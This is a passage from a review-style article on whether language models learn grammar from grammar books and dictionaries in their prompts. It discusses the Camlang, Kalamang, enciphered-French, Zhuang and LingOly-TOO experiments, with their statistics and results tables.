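With so few questions, the scores are imprecise. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well, is Wilson's formula:

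$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers, *n* is 47 and *z* is 1.96. GPT-5's 22 correct answers give an interval from 33% to 61%, and the student's 41 give one from 75% to 94%. The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Comparisons among the models are much less certain. DeepSeek-R1's interval runs from 28% to 55% and overlaps most of GPT-5's. GPT-5 answered only two fewer questions correctly when it had to use search tools. Random guessing would match or beat GPT-4o's score about one time in four.

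The interval around the student's score accounts for luck with the questions but not for differences between people. A linguistics student at Oxford already knows what a case or a nominalised verb is. This one was also patient, spending about 11 minutes on each question and nearly nine hours on the whole test, while GPT-5 took under two minutes a question. One success is enough to show that the grammar book and dictionary contain what a person needs, which is what Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know. It is weak evidence of how most people would do, a limitation Camlang shares with the Kalamang comparison.

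### Does word matching count?

One question, *nosṇa müś ńer. meni myvá ghöt?*, asks what a child who wants to survive has to do. The options are to study, fall down, play, ask questions or eat, plus "none of the above". Anyone who recognises "live", "need" and "eat" will choose "eat" without knowing the subject of either sentence. All the systems got it right, even GPT-4o, which recognised only one word of the question, *meni* ("what"), and picked its answer because it "seems to be a simple and direct match".

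Word matching arguably deserves some credit, because finding the right dictionary entry is part of reading a foreign language. In Camlang, even that takes some grammar. The dictionary lists "need" as *xöt*, but the word appears in the question as *ghöt*, and the verb *fa* ("do") is hard to spot in *myvá*. People take shortcuts too. Of the student's 41 correct answers, 15 failed the strict standard.

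An answer that a reader could reach from the key words alone doesn't show whether the reader knows the grammar, since a reader who knew it would choose the same option. Zimmerman and colleagues, who take the opposite view of what models can do, also warn that plausible output does not reveal the process behind it. Tests can avoid this problem by asking questions that word matching gets wrong, such as who followed whom, but commonsense questions are rarely of that kind.

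A simpler check, which Liu and colleagues did not run, would be to give the models the dictionary without the grammar book. If GPT-5 still scored 47%, the grammar book would have contributed nothing, and their conclusion would have much stronger support. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) made this comparison for translation with Xibe, a real language of north-western China, using two small Gemma 4 models. Adding the relevant grammar rules to the dictionary entries lowered chrF from about 27 to 22 for one model and from 27 to 16 for the other, but another language model, used as a judge, rated the translations higher. Even this control can therefore be inconclusive if the measures disagree.

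### Learning by conversation

Camlang's rules are written down, whereas *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn an invented language, Tinkatongue, through conversation. The other speaker was a simple program that responded only to Tinkatongue. The prompt included no vocabulary and described only the outward form of the language: every word has two syllables, every sentence has three words, and a conversation consists of four sentences, each of which shares a word with the one before.

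If the model produced a valid sentence, the program replied with *koro* and the next line of the conversation. If not, it replied *moko lira bani* and the conversation started again. The goal was to complete three conversations.

Three small models had ten attempts each, and none completed a conversation within 100 responses. On average, 34% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's sentences were valid, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% for GPT-4o mini. In one transcript, Gemini rearranged the same few words 22 times, repeating at least one combination that had already failed, before it echoed the program's opening sentence and got its first *koro*. The results were similar in a second language with the same structure but different words.

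This is weak support for the sceptics because Tinkatongue has almost nothing in it to learn. Its sentences have no meanings and no rule generates them. Swain and colleagues drew up 25 conversations, and any sentence that is not in them counts as invalid. The listed sentences use 25 different words, which could form 15,625 three-word sequences, so more than 99% of the sequences that fit the basic pattern are wrong. A learner who had understood everything in the prompt could do little better than remember the program's sentences and try them out. The study also had no human comparison. One of the reported measures, recovery from negative feedback, is perfect even in attempts where the model never produced a valid sentence, so it is hard to interpret.

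The experiment suggests that these models explored badly and made poor use of feedback, but it doesn't show whether they could learn a language with meanings and a grammar.

### When the prompt contradicts what a model knows

The second half of the position is that models fill gaps with what they already know. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from Jeong and colleagues, who studied existing constructed languages. They estimated how often each language appears in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. Among languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones, those that appeared more often were translated better, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two translation directions. Frequency made little difference for languages with made-up vocabulary.

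That experiment gave the models no teaching material. When the researchers added the closest dictionary entries to the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.8 points on languages with made-up words and 5.1 on those with borrowed ones. The model relied on familiar vocabulary when there was some, but it could also use new vocabulary from the prompt.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) tested what models do when the prompt contradicts what they know. It gave familiar Mandarin nouns false meanings and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them into English. For example, a prompt might say that *mǎnóng*, "programmer", means "apple". If models fell back on what they knew, they would keep writing "programmer", but they used the supplied meaning in 75% of responses. They used it 64% of the time even when the sentence only made sense with the old meaning,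 and 60% of the time when the prompt told them to ignore the new definition.

Prior knowledge had some effect. The models adopted new meanings for 71% of common words and 79% of rare ones, and the smallest DeepSeek model did so only a quarter of the time. But in every model family that Wu and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger model followed the prompt more often. This is evidence against the idea that models fall back on familiar vocabulary, at least when the prompt supplies an alternative. The models could still be matching words, since a word matcher would also use the meanings given in the prompt.

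Grammar is harder to isolate. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, isolated it using pairs of artificial languages that a computer generated from formal rules. Each rule describes a structure in both languages. For example, a verb phrase might be a verb followed by its object in the first language and the reverse in the second. The model receives all the rules, including those that pair up the vocabulary, and a sentence to translate. Only one translation is normally correct, so the researchers could score answers by exact match.

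GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules. It handled changes of word order well, even when the new order was one that fewer than 1% of human languages use. Its most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the new vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. A model that only matched words would instead choose the right words and put them in the wrong order.

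Two other results fit the sceptics' position better. GPT-5 did worst on agreement when the target language marked person and number on its verbs and the source language did not. Its accuracy also varied with the script, even though the grammar stayed the same. It did best in Latin letters, worse in Cyrillic and worse still in Hebrew, and it got nothing right in Hebrew with vowel marks. Petty and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to produce character sequences like those in the training data.

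If the same holds for Camlang, GPT-5 may have struggled more because it had to keep track of so much at once than because it ignored the grammar. It had to search 1,511 entries for stems that sound changes had made hard to recognise, then apply several rules to each word.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a Camlang score for a 2026 model. Liu and colleagues posted their paper in August 2025 as work in progress and have not posted a later version. They held back the full grammar book and dictionary to keep them out of training data, which also prevents other researchers from testing newer models.

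The closest evidence comes from the unpublished Olympiad problems of 2026, on which the jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5. A gold medal required 70, and the score would have placed the model fourth among 255 contestants. Sánchez and colleagues found that the leading models may know something about the languages, but this did not significantly help them. Word matching does not plausibly explain such a high score, because the jury also awards points for stating the rules. However, the jury noticed that models tended to analyse each question afresh, while students built one analysis for the whole problem.

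The claim that leading models mostly match words describes DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in 2025 fairly well and GPT-5 only in part. On short puzzles, it probably doesn't describe the best models of 2026 at all. But these puzzles fit on a page or two, and Petty and colleagues found that performance dropped with larger grammars, so the same models may not do as well with a whole grammar book and dictionary.

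## Whether grammatical explanations help or only translated examples do

If a model translates better with a grammar book in its prompt, the improvement could come from the rules or from the translated examples. To use a rule, the model has to understand a general statement and apply it to words that aren't in it, whereas it may only need to find a similar sentence and swap some words to use an example. The difference matters most for sentences that no example resembles, such as "The dog follows the birds" in Kelpan.

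The answer also affects which languages could get translation software. Aycock and colleagues note that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, but most have very few translated sentences. If models can learn from grammatical explanations, much of the necessary material already exists. If they can't, linguists who want such software should focus on collecting translations.

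### Splitting the Kalamang book

Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang grammar book into its translated examples, about 18,000 words, and everything else, about 81,000 words. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book or one of the two parts and had it translate 100 test sentences. The table compares the chrF++ scores for these prompts and some others.

| Prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
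|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's example sentences, without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The book's example sentences, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five similar sentences for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples didn't improve translation into English. Translation into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole grammar book than with the examples alone, but most of that gap closed when the researchers set out the example sentences neatly with their glosses. Removing the examples lowered scores far more, by about 12 points into Kalamang and 7 into English.

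The glosses make this question harder to answer, because a gloss is a form of grammatical analysis. Gemini scored 7 points higher when translating into Kalamang with glossed sentences than with plain ones, so it may have used grammatical information from labels rather than prose. But glosses also give the meaning of each stem, as a dictionary would, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

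The best score in this table for translating into Kalamang came from prompts that averaged under 1,000 words. For each word in the sentence to be translated, the researchers picked the five example sentences from the book that best matched it. Gemini did better with these examples than with the whole book, which is a hundred times as long.

### Is it only vocabulary?

The explanations alone still doubled Gemini's score compared with no help, but this may not show that it learned from rules, because explanations of Kalamang grammar also mention Kalamang words and their meanings. A word list with no grammar did better than the explanations in both directions, though only slightly when translating into English.

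Aycock and colleagues tested this idea with a regression. For each prompt, they calculated its vocabulary coverage, meaning the share of the different words in the test set that appeared somewhere in the prompt. They then fitted a straight line for each translation direction:

$$\text{chrF++} = a + b \times \text{coverage}$$

No prompt containing explanations scored clearly above the line, as it should have if the explanations had taught Gemini much beyond vocabulary. Every prompt fell within the 95% confidence interval, and the relationship between coverage and score was statistically significant in both directions. The researchers concluded that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained.

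This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily be missed, since each prompt supplies only one data point for the fitted line. A prompt with more example sentences also shows more grammar in use, so the effect of covering more of the needed words is hard to separate from the effect of seeing more grammar. When the researchers added the word list and 400 more sentence pairs to both prompts, the whole book still beat its unglossed example sentences by 3 points for translation into Kalamang, though not into English. Either the explanations or the glosses might account for that lead.

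The researchers also trained NLLB, a specialised translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs without the explanations. This further training took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but 28.6 into English, compared with Gemini's 34.4.

NLLB's result shows that a model can score 34 when translating into Kalamang without using any grammatical prose, so a score at that level isn't evidence that a model learned from the explanations. The result doesn't show how Gemini translated, because two systems can reach the same score in different ways.

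### Tasks that depend more on grammar

Translation may be a poor test of grammatical learning, so Aycock and colleagues added two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In the first, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled copy. The hardest version swapped two neighbouring words, and the easiest shuffled the whole sentence. In the second, it had to write the gloss for each of 97 sentences.

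For these tasks the researchers also tried a different kind of explanation, based on Grambank. This is a database in which linguists record standard facts about languages, such as their word order and whether their nouns have cases. The researchers used a template to turn the entries for Kalamang and English into text, with a short explanation of each feature. Although the text only summarised the two languages, it was about 68,000 tokens long.

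Gemini did best at spotting scrambled sentences when it had the book's examples and this feature summary, scoring up to 3 percentage points higher than with the examples alone. On glossing, it labelled 46.1% of morphemes correctly with both, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone.

Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information if it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it. The glossing result supports this only weakly. The summary added 0.7 points on a small test, and the share of whole words that Gemini glossed correctly fell slightly. A simple classifier that relied on how often each label occurs got 44.0% of morphemes right. There is clearer evidence that the book's own prose didn't help even with glossing, since including it made the glosses worse.

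*Explain-then-Process* (2025) found a larger benefit from stated rules when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A large model wrote an explanation of the relevant rule, and three small models used it while reasoning step by step. On average, this brought them within 5.8 percentage points of GPT-4-class models and cut the gap by 56%. But the test languages were English, Chinese and Russian, so the explanations may have helped the models apply rules they had already partly learned.

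### Other languages, other books

Kalamang could be a special case, so Aycock and colleagues repeated the split with Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent. In Nepali, no version of the book changed the score by more than a point. In Guarani, the book lowered the score. When translating into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations.

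In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, including Kalamang. They gave the model dictionary entries, then added translated sentences, and finally added an entire grammar book. When translating from English, the model scored highest with just the dictionary entries and sentences for 12 languages, and with the book added for only 3. When translating into English, its best prompt included the book for 6 languages, but it did best with no material for another 6.

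The book tended to be most useful for languages the model knew least about. Five of the languages have very little text online, and for four of these the book produced the best translations into English. For Natugu, a language of the Solomon Islands, it raised the score from 9.9 to 23.7. But the book could also make translations worse. When GPT-4 Turbo translated into Kimbundu, a language of Angola, adding the book to the words and sentences lowered its score from 26.2 to 14.4.

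Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars are best suited to languages with fewer than about 1,000 translated sentences available. Because they left the examples in each book, their results can't show whether any benefit came from the explanations. Many of the books were also scans with damaged tables and stray page headers, which may have made the prose harder to use.

Much of a grammar book is irrelevant to any one sentence. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, avoided this problem in their work on Manchu, an endangered language of north-east China, by giving GPT-4o only the passages about the grammatical features in each sentence. The dictionary raised chrF from 21.7 to 32.7, and ten similar translated sentences raised it to 33.7. Adding the grammar passages then left it between 33.1 and 33.8, depending on which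 book they came from and whether they included examples.

Part of the reason may be that the dictionary in this study already gave the model some of the grammar, through short explanations of Manchu suffixes that had added about a point on their own. Asking GPT-4o to analyse the grammar before translating also lowered its scores a little, apparently because mistakes in the analysis carried over into the translation.

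### A grammar book for enciphered French

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, by Malik Marmonier, Rachel Bawden and Benoît Sagot. They wanted languages that no model could know but that still had the regularities of a real grammar, so they used a cipher that replaced some letters with single letters and others with pairs. Modern encryption would have destroyed the patterns that link one form of a word to another. Simple letter-for-letter ciphers keep those patterns, but models can often decode them.

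In one of these ciphers, *a* becomes *r*, *l* becomes *c* and *s* becomes *çà*. The French word *cheval* ("horse") becomes *jeugzorc*, and its irregular plural, *chevaux*, becomes *jeugzorvàt*. French nouns in *-al* usually have plurals in *-aux*, so nouns in *-rc* in the new language usually have plurals in *-rvàt*. A model that adds the regular plural ending instead produces *jeugzorcçà*, the equivalent of the incorrect French plural *chevals*.

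Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher. In half of the French items, the researchers also reversed the order of the letters, so that suffixes became prefixes and sentences ran backwards. They rewrote the grammar to match. Other items used enciphered Latin.

Suppose the task is to translate "the large horses". The model, GPT-4o-mini, saw one of three prompts:

- **Dictionary:** the entries *jeugzorc*, "horse", and *harwde*, "large".
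- **Dictionary and examples:** the same entries, plus the translated examples from the relevant part of the grammar, such as the enciphered word for "newspapers", *journaux*.
- **Dictionary and rules:** the same entries, plus the relevant part of the grammar itself, with its rules, exceptions and examples.

The correct answer is *cgçà harwdeçà jeugzorvàt*. The prompt with rules also contains the examples, so if it works better than the prompt with only the examples, the explanations must have helped. Most of the test words do not appear in the grammar, so the model usually had to apply a rule to a new word and could not copy a finished form.

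The next table gives the percentage of exactly correct translations from English when GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step.

| What the model had to produce | Example | With examples | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | the corals | 15 | 66 |
| Masculine plural noun and adjective | the new games | 2.5 | 31 |
| Feminine plural noun and adjective | the pretty houses | 0 | 3 |
| Verb form | we would choose | 6 | 20 |
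| Verb and plural noun | she was admiring the corals | 0 | 8 |
| Verb, masculine plural noun and adjective | I chose the generous thugs | 0 | 2 |
| Verb, feminine plural noun and adjective | he will bury the red ants | 0 | 0 |
| Clause with participle agreement (3 types) | the crosses that we chose | 0 | 0 |
| Latin sentence (4 types) | the horse fears the pirate | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Average of all 14 types | | 1.8 | 9.5 |

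With the dictionary alone, the model got nothing right, but this result is not very informative because the dictionary covered only nouns, adjectives and verbs. The prompt for "the large horses", for example, had no entry for "the", so the model apparently could not have given a fully correct answer. Comparing examples with rules is more informative. For plain plurals, the model scored 15% with examples and 66% with rules.

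Those plurals account for half of the 9.5% average, and accuracy dropped quickly as the phrases got harder. It fell from 31% on phrases like "the new games" to 3% on phrases like "the pretty houses". The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine, so for phrases like the second the model had to form the feminine first and then the plural.

Some of this drop follows from the scoring. If a model gets each part of a sentence right with probability $p_i$, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting everything right is

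$$P(\text{all correct}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

GPT-4o-mini got 66% of plural nouns and 20% of verb forms right. Multiplying these rates predicts 13% accuracy on sentences that need both, but the model got 8% right. With only 100 sentences of each type, that difference could be due to chance. The model may therefore have been no worse at applying the rules together than separately, though it made too many verb errors to get many longer sentences right.

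Translation into English was easier. GPT-4o-mini, again reasoning step by step, averaged 32.4% with rules, 22.8% with examples and 2.4% with the dictionary. It translated every plural noun correctly with the rules and 68% with the examples. For Latin, however, it did slightly better with examples alone. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that the model can learn from explanations, but that this ability weakens as the grammar gets more complex. They tested only one model, and improving it with further training is a separate matter.

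### How much the two results conflict

Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models use grammatical explanations effectively in translation, while Marmonier and colleagues found clear evidence that one model does. Differences between the experiments could explain much of this disagreement.

One difference is how answers are scored. The wrong phrase *cgçà harwdeçà jeugzorcçà* gets zero on exact match but about 79 out of 100 on chrF++, the measure used for Kalamang. Learning the plural rule would raise the phrase's score by 100 points on exact match but only about 21 on chrF++. A missing word usually lowers a chrF++ score more than a wrong ending does, so chrF++ favours material that supplies vocabulary.

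The tests also differed in whether the model had to search for the rule. GPT-4o-mini received the words it needed and a passage chosen to fit the sentence. Gemini had to find the relevant remarks in 81,000 words of linguistic description, and its explanations-only prompt had no proper word list.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Read it in Two Steps*, tested these factors separately. They collected 109 grammar rules for Zhuang, a language of southern China, and 608 phrases and sentences that each require a particular rule. One rule puts the adjective after the noun, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". The prompt always supplied the meanings of the words. The table shows chrF++ scores for Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024.

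| Added to the word meanings | Chinese into Zhuang | Zhuang into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| A random rule | 49.3 | 29.0 |
| The relevant rule | 78.7 | 50.5 |
| Two examples of the rule in use | 80.1 | 61.3 |
| The relevant rule and two examples | 91.0 | 68.0 |
| All 109 rules | 64.2 | 42.6 |

With the vocabulary held constant, the relevant rule helped the model a great deal. Examples helped somewhat more, and the model did best with both, so the rule contained information that two examples did not. Giving the model all 109 rules lost about half of the benefit when translating into Zhuang and more than a third into Chinese, even though the full list was only about 4,000 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to pick out the relevant rule from the list, it succeeded only about half the time, compared with 85 to 89% when they asked about each rule separately.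 The Kalamang book is far longer, so finding the right passage in it was presumably even harder.

They also tried the Kalamang grammar. When the prompt already included the vocabulary, adding the relevant passage raised Qwen's score from 34.6 to 39.2 for translation into English and from 63.8 to 67.3 for translation into Kalamang. Adding a random passage made almost no difference. The gains are modest, but the prompt explained only one rule and most Kalamang sentences depend on several. These results suggest that the book's prose can help a model when the prompt includes the necessary vocabulary and the relevant passage.

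The Zhuang results also show that the choice of score affects how well a model appears to combine rules. On 96 sentences that required two rules, Qwen's translations into Zhuang scored 47.9 when it was given neither rule, 64.0 with one and 73.9 with both. This score gives partial credit, so progress looks steady, whereas exact match on enciphered French makes performance appear to fall sharply when rules are combined. Hard rules, which typically involve two or more changes to the sentence, still helped less than easy ones. In translation into Chinese, the relevant rule raised the score from 24.2 to 34.6 for hard rules and from 29.5 to 65.6 for easy ones.

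Models can therefore learn from grammatical explanations in at least some cases. But the models tested in 2024 seem to have got little from the explanations in a complete grammar book beyond the words those explanations contained. This makes the early Kalamang scores weaker evidence of learning from rules, though a model could still have learned grammar from the book's examples.

### Does good translation show a grasp of grammar?

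All of these experiments except the glossing and judgement tasks measure grammatical learning through translation. In *Do Large Language Models Grasp the Grammar?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used a grammar book of Luxembourgish to build questions about its grammar, and compared how well models answered them with how well they translate the language. The correlation between the two was positive but weak.

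Larger models did well overall because they were good with meaning, but they remained weak on morphology and syntax. They had particular trouble with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature. Li and colleagues found that strong reasoning ability was a promising way to improve on these weaknesses.

The study doesn't test learning from a prompt, because Luxembourgish is not new to these models and is closely related to German. But it suggests caution about using translation scores to judge how well a model has learned grammar. A model can translate well with a poor grasp of the grammar, and it might learn some grammar from an explanation without its translation score changing much.

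### What newer models do with rules

Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini came out in 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the models of late 2026. Some could reason step by step when asked, but none had the extensive reasoning training of later models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Kalamang split with a leading reasoning model, so the closest evidence comes from other languages.

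GPT-5 translated almost perfectly between small artificial languages from a prompt that contained rules and no translated sentences. Petty and colleagues present this as a correction to the Kalamang result, but also as an upper limit on one part of the task. Their rules were formal and complete, with an exact counterpart for every word, whereas a linguist's prose leaves much more to interpretation. They did not test whether adding examples would help with the larger grammars, on which GPT-5 did poorly.

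*Reasoning over Grammar*, by several of the researchers behind the Manchu study, returned to real languages, testing models from 2025 and 2026 on translation into English from Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. One prompt gave only dictionary entries, and another added a list of relevant rules. A third replaced the list with a worked analysis that went through the sentence phrase by phrase, introduced each rule where it applied, and left blanks for the model to fill with translations. The table shows two of the six models. "Judge" is a rating out of 100 given by a language model.

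| Model and prompt | Xibe, chrF | Xibe, judge | Chintang, chrF | Chintang, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, dictionary | 34.6 | 55.7 | 28.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with rules | 35.9 | 59.7 | 31.6 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with worked analysis | 37.4 | 63.3 | 36.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, dictionary | 10.4 | 44.5 | 9.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, with rules | 6.7 | 28.6 | 5.9 | 25.1 |
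| Qwen3 4B Thinking, with worked analysis | 17.5 | 41.8 | 13.1 | 48.6 |

The list of rules helped Gemma 4 31B, the largest model in the study, on both measures in both languages. It made the small Qwen model worse, although that model is built to reason before it answers. A reasoning mode alone is evidently not enough to make the rules useful, and size may matter more.

The worked analysis helped most models far more than the list did, especially in Chintang. The analysis also specifies how the words in the sentence relate to each other, although the researchers describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information. These relations come from linguists' annotations, so the model is spared much of the parsing. This fits the results from Zhuang, where the model could often apply a rule but had trouble working out which one it needed.

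Even when given the analysis, Gemma 4 31B made at least one mistake in the intermediate phrases for 82 of the 151 Xibe sentences. The judge gave its final translations an average score of 54 for those sentences and 74 for the rest. Harder sentences probably cause more mistakes in both the intermediate phrases and the final translations, so the intermediate mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

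## Whether scores survive when a familiar language is disguised

A model that solves a puzzle about Finnish may have inferred the rules from the examples, or it may have already learned Finnish in training. Experimenters can test this by giving the model the same puzzle in normal spelling and in changed spelling, much as in the enciphered-French experiment. Both versions require the same reasoning, so a lower score on the disguised one suggests that the model had been relying on what it learned about Finnish in training.

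### LingOly and its no-context control

The largest experiment of this kind builds on LingOly, a benchmark that Bean and colleagues released in 2024. According to Khouja and colleagues, LingOly consists of puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad in more than 90 low-resource languages. The competition rarely reuses a language. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* found 206 languages in the 235 puzzles on the competition's website, and 186 of them appear only once.

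The puzzles have five levels of difficulty. The two easiest, Breakthrough and Foundation, are for pupils aged 10 to 14. The hardest, Round 2, is one stage below the international contest. Bean and colleagues tested eleven models, and *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus had the best exact-match results.

Bean and colleagues also checked for prior knowledge by running a no-context control, where any correct answers must come from guessing, memorised answers or knowledge of the language. They found that models scored higher on languages with more resources.

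This control detects whether a model can translate a sentence unaided, but it can miss weaker knowledge of the language. A model might be unable to produce the right Finnish form by itself but able to recognise a familiar ending after seeing a few examples. That would raise its score on the full puzzle but leave its control score at zero. Changing the spelling removes this help too.

### Swapping letters without breaking the puzzle

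LingOly-TOO (Khouja et al., ICLR 2026) disguises 82 of the competition's puzzles, which contain 1,005 separate answers.

The first step was to remove clues to the language's identity. One puzzle originally introduced Ulwa as a language of Nicaragua with quite a few loanwords from English. The new version mentions only the loanwords and calls the language "Language X". Specialists then listed each language's graphemes, which are units of spelling such as a single letter or the English *sh*. For each puzzle, they wrote rules about which graphemes could replace which. A program picked up to six random swaps that obeyed the rules and applied each one to both the puzzle and its answers.

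A Turkish puzzle shows why the rules are necessary. Turkish has a suffix meaning "without", like the English "-less", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to.

| Suffix | Vowels it follows |
|---|---|
| -sız | a, ı |
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |

The two vowels in each row have the same lip shape and a similar tongue position, forward or back in the mouth. A solver who notices this can choose the suffix even for a vowel the examples don't cover.

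Suppose the disguise carelessly swapped *a* and *ü* and left the other vowels alone. Words with *ö* or *a* would now take *-saz*, and words with *ü* or *ı* would take *-sız*. The sound of *ü* doesn't suggest *ı*, so a solver could choose the right suffix for a word with *ü* only if an example showed that pairing. The puzzle would be much harder and perhaps impossible.

A safe swap moves whole pairs. For example, *e* and *i* can become *o* and *u*, as long as *o* and *u* become another of the pairs. If each pair keeps its internal order, the four pairs can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, including the original, compared with 8! = 40,320 ways for eight vowels without any restriction.

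The rules for replacing letters differ from puzzle to puzzle. In one about Somali verbs, the "I" form ends in *-ay* and the "he" or "she" form in *-tay*, but the *t* becomes *d* after certain throat consonants and merges with some other consonants. The specialists therefore left *t*, *d*, *dh* and *sh* unchanged, divided the remaining letters into four groups, and replaced letters only with others from the same group. The groups were the throat consonants *q*, *c*, *x* and *'*; the consonants *l*, *r*, *w* and *y*; the other eight consonants; and the five vowels.

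The program also made sure that every letter in a group changed, by arranging the group in a random cycle in which each letter becomes the next. A group of *n* letters has (*n* − 1)! such cycles, so the number of possible disguises for the Somali puzzle is

$$3! \times 3! \times 7! \times 4! = 4{,}354{,}560$$

Some other puzzles have such tight constraints that they allow fewer than six.

Certain words kept their spelling because solvers need to recognise them. In a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many competitors had started by guessing that *bòkòsè* was a loanword for "box". The names of people, deities and sacred places also stayed the same. Two medallists from the international contest, who had no other part in the project, checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and confirmed that they could still be solved with the same reasoning.

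### Three scores

The benchmark uses exact match. For a question with *m* parts, let $L_{k,p}$ be 1 if the model answers part *k* correctly in version *p*, and 0 if it doesn't. Version 0 is the original and versions 1 to 6 are the disguised ones. The question then has three scores:

$$\text{original} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} L_{k,0}$$

$$\text{disguised} = \frac{1}{6m}\sum_{p=1}^{6}\sum_{k=1}^{m} L_{k,p}$$

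$$\text{worst version} = \frac{1}{m}\,\min_{p}\sum_{k=1}^{m} L_{k,p}$$

Each score is then averaged over the questions in a puzzle, and over the 82 puzzles.

Suppose a question has four parts, and a model gets all four right in the original and 3, 3, 2, 4, 1 and 3 right in the six disguised versions. Its original score is 1, its disguised score is 16/24, or 0.67, and its worst-version score is 1/4, or 0.25.

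### How far the scores fell

Khouja and colleagues tested fifteen models or model settings. The best score on the original puzzles was about 0.59. GPT-5 did best on the disguised ones, scoring 0.48 overall, with a range from 0.81 at the easiest level to 0.31 at the hardest.

Models that reasoned for longer did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the disguised puzzles with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.31 on its high reasoning setting and 0.13 on its low one. The low setting gave no answer to 17% of the prompts, mostly because it reached its token limit, but excluding those prompts did not change its rank.

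The losses were largest for well-known languages. Scores dropped by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 0.57 on the Italian one. Some of the disguises raised scores on a few puzzles, including those on Navajo and Tadaksahak, a West African language.

To test the pattern across all the puzzles, Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers to estimate how much text a language has. This estimate is rough, since Finnish has only about five million speakers but plenty of text online. At the two hardest levels, scores fell significantly more when the disguised language had more speakers. The researchers suggest that when a puzzle is too hard for a model to work out, the model can guess better in a language it has seen a lot of.

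GPT-5's worst-version score was 0.29, which Khouja and colleagues take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. Some drop is expected, though, because the lowest of several results is usually below their average even when the versions are equally hard. If every question had one part and GPT-5 had an independent 48% chance of getting it right in each version, its worst-version score would be about 0.48⁶, or 0.01. The actual score is far higher, so GPT-5 must have solved many questions reliably in every spelling. The researchers report no repeated runs of a single version, so it is unclear how much of the remaining inconsistency comes from the spelling and how much from ordinary variation between attempts.

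They also read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning for two puzzles where it had answered questions correctly in every version. In places, it identified the parts of words, inferred their meanings and applied them, whatever the spelling. Elsewhere, it repeated the same analysis several times and sometimes reached different conclusions.

### Knowledge of the language or memorised answers

The original puzzles and their solutions are on the web, so a model might have done better on them because it had memorised the answers. Two further experiments help to distinguish memorisation from knowledge of the language.

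One was a no-context control with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using 30 disguises per puzzle. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of answer | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, disguised | Llama, original | Llama, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Single digits | 16 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Single letters | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Words, phrases and other longer answers | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

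(The first row also includes a small number of yes-or-no questions.)

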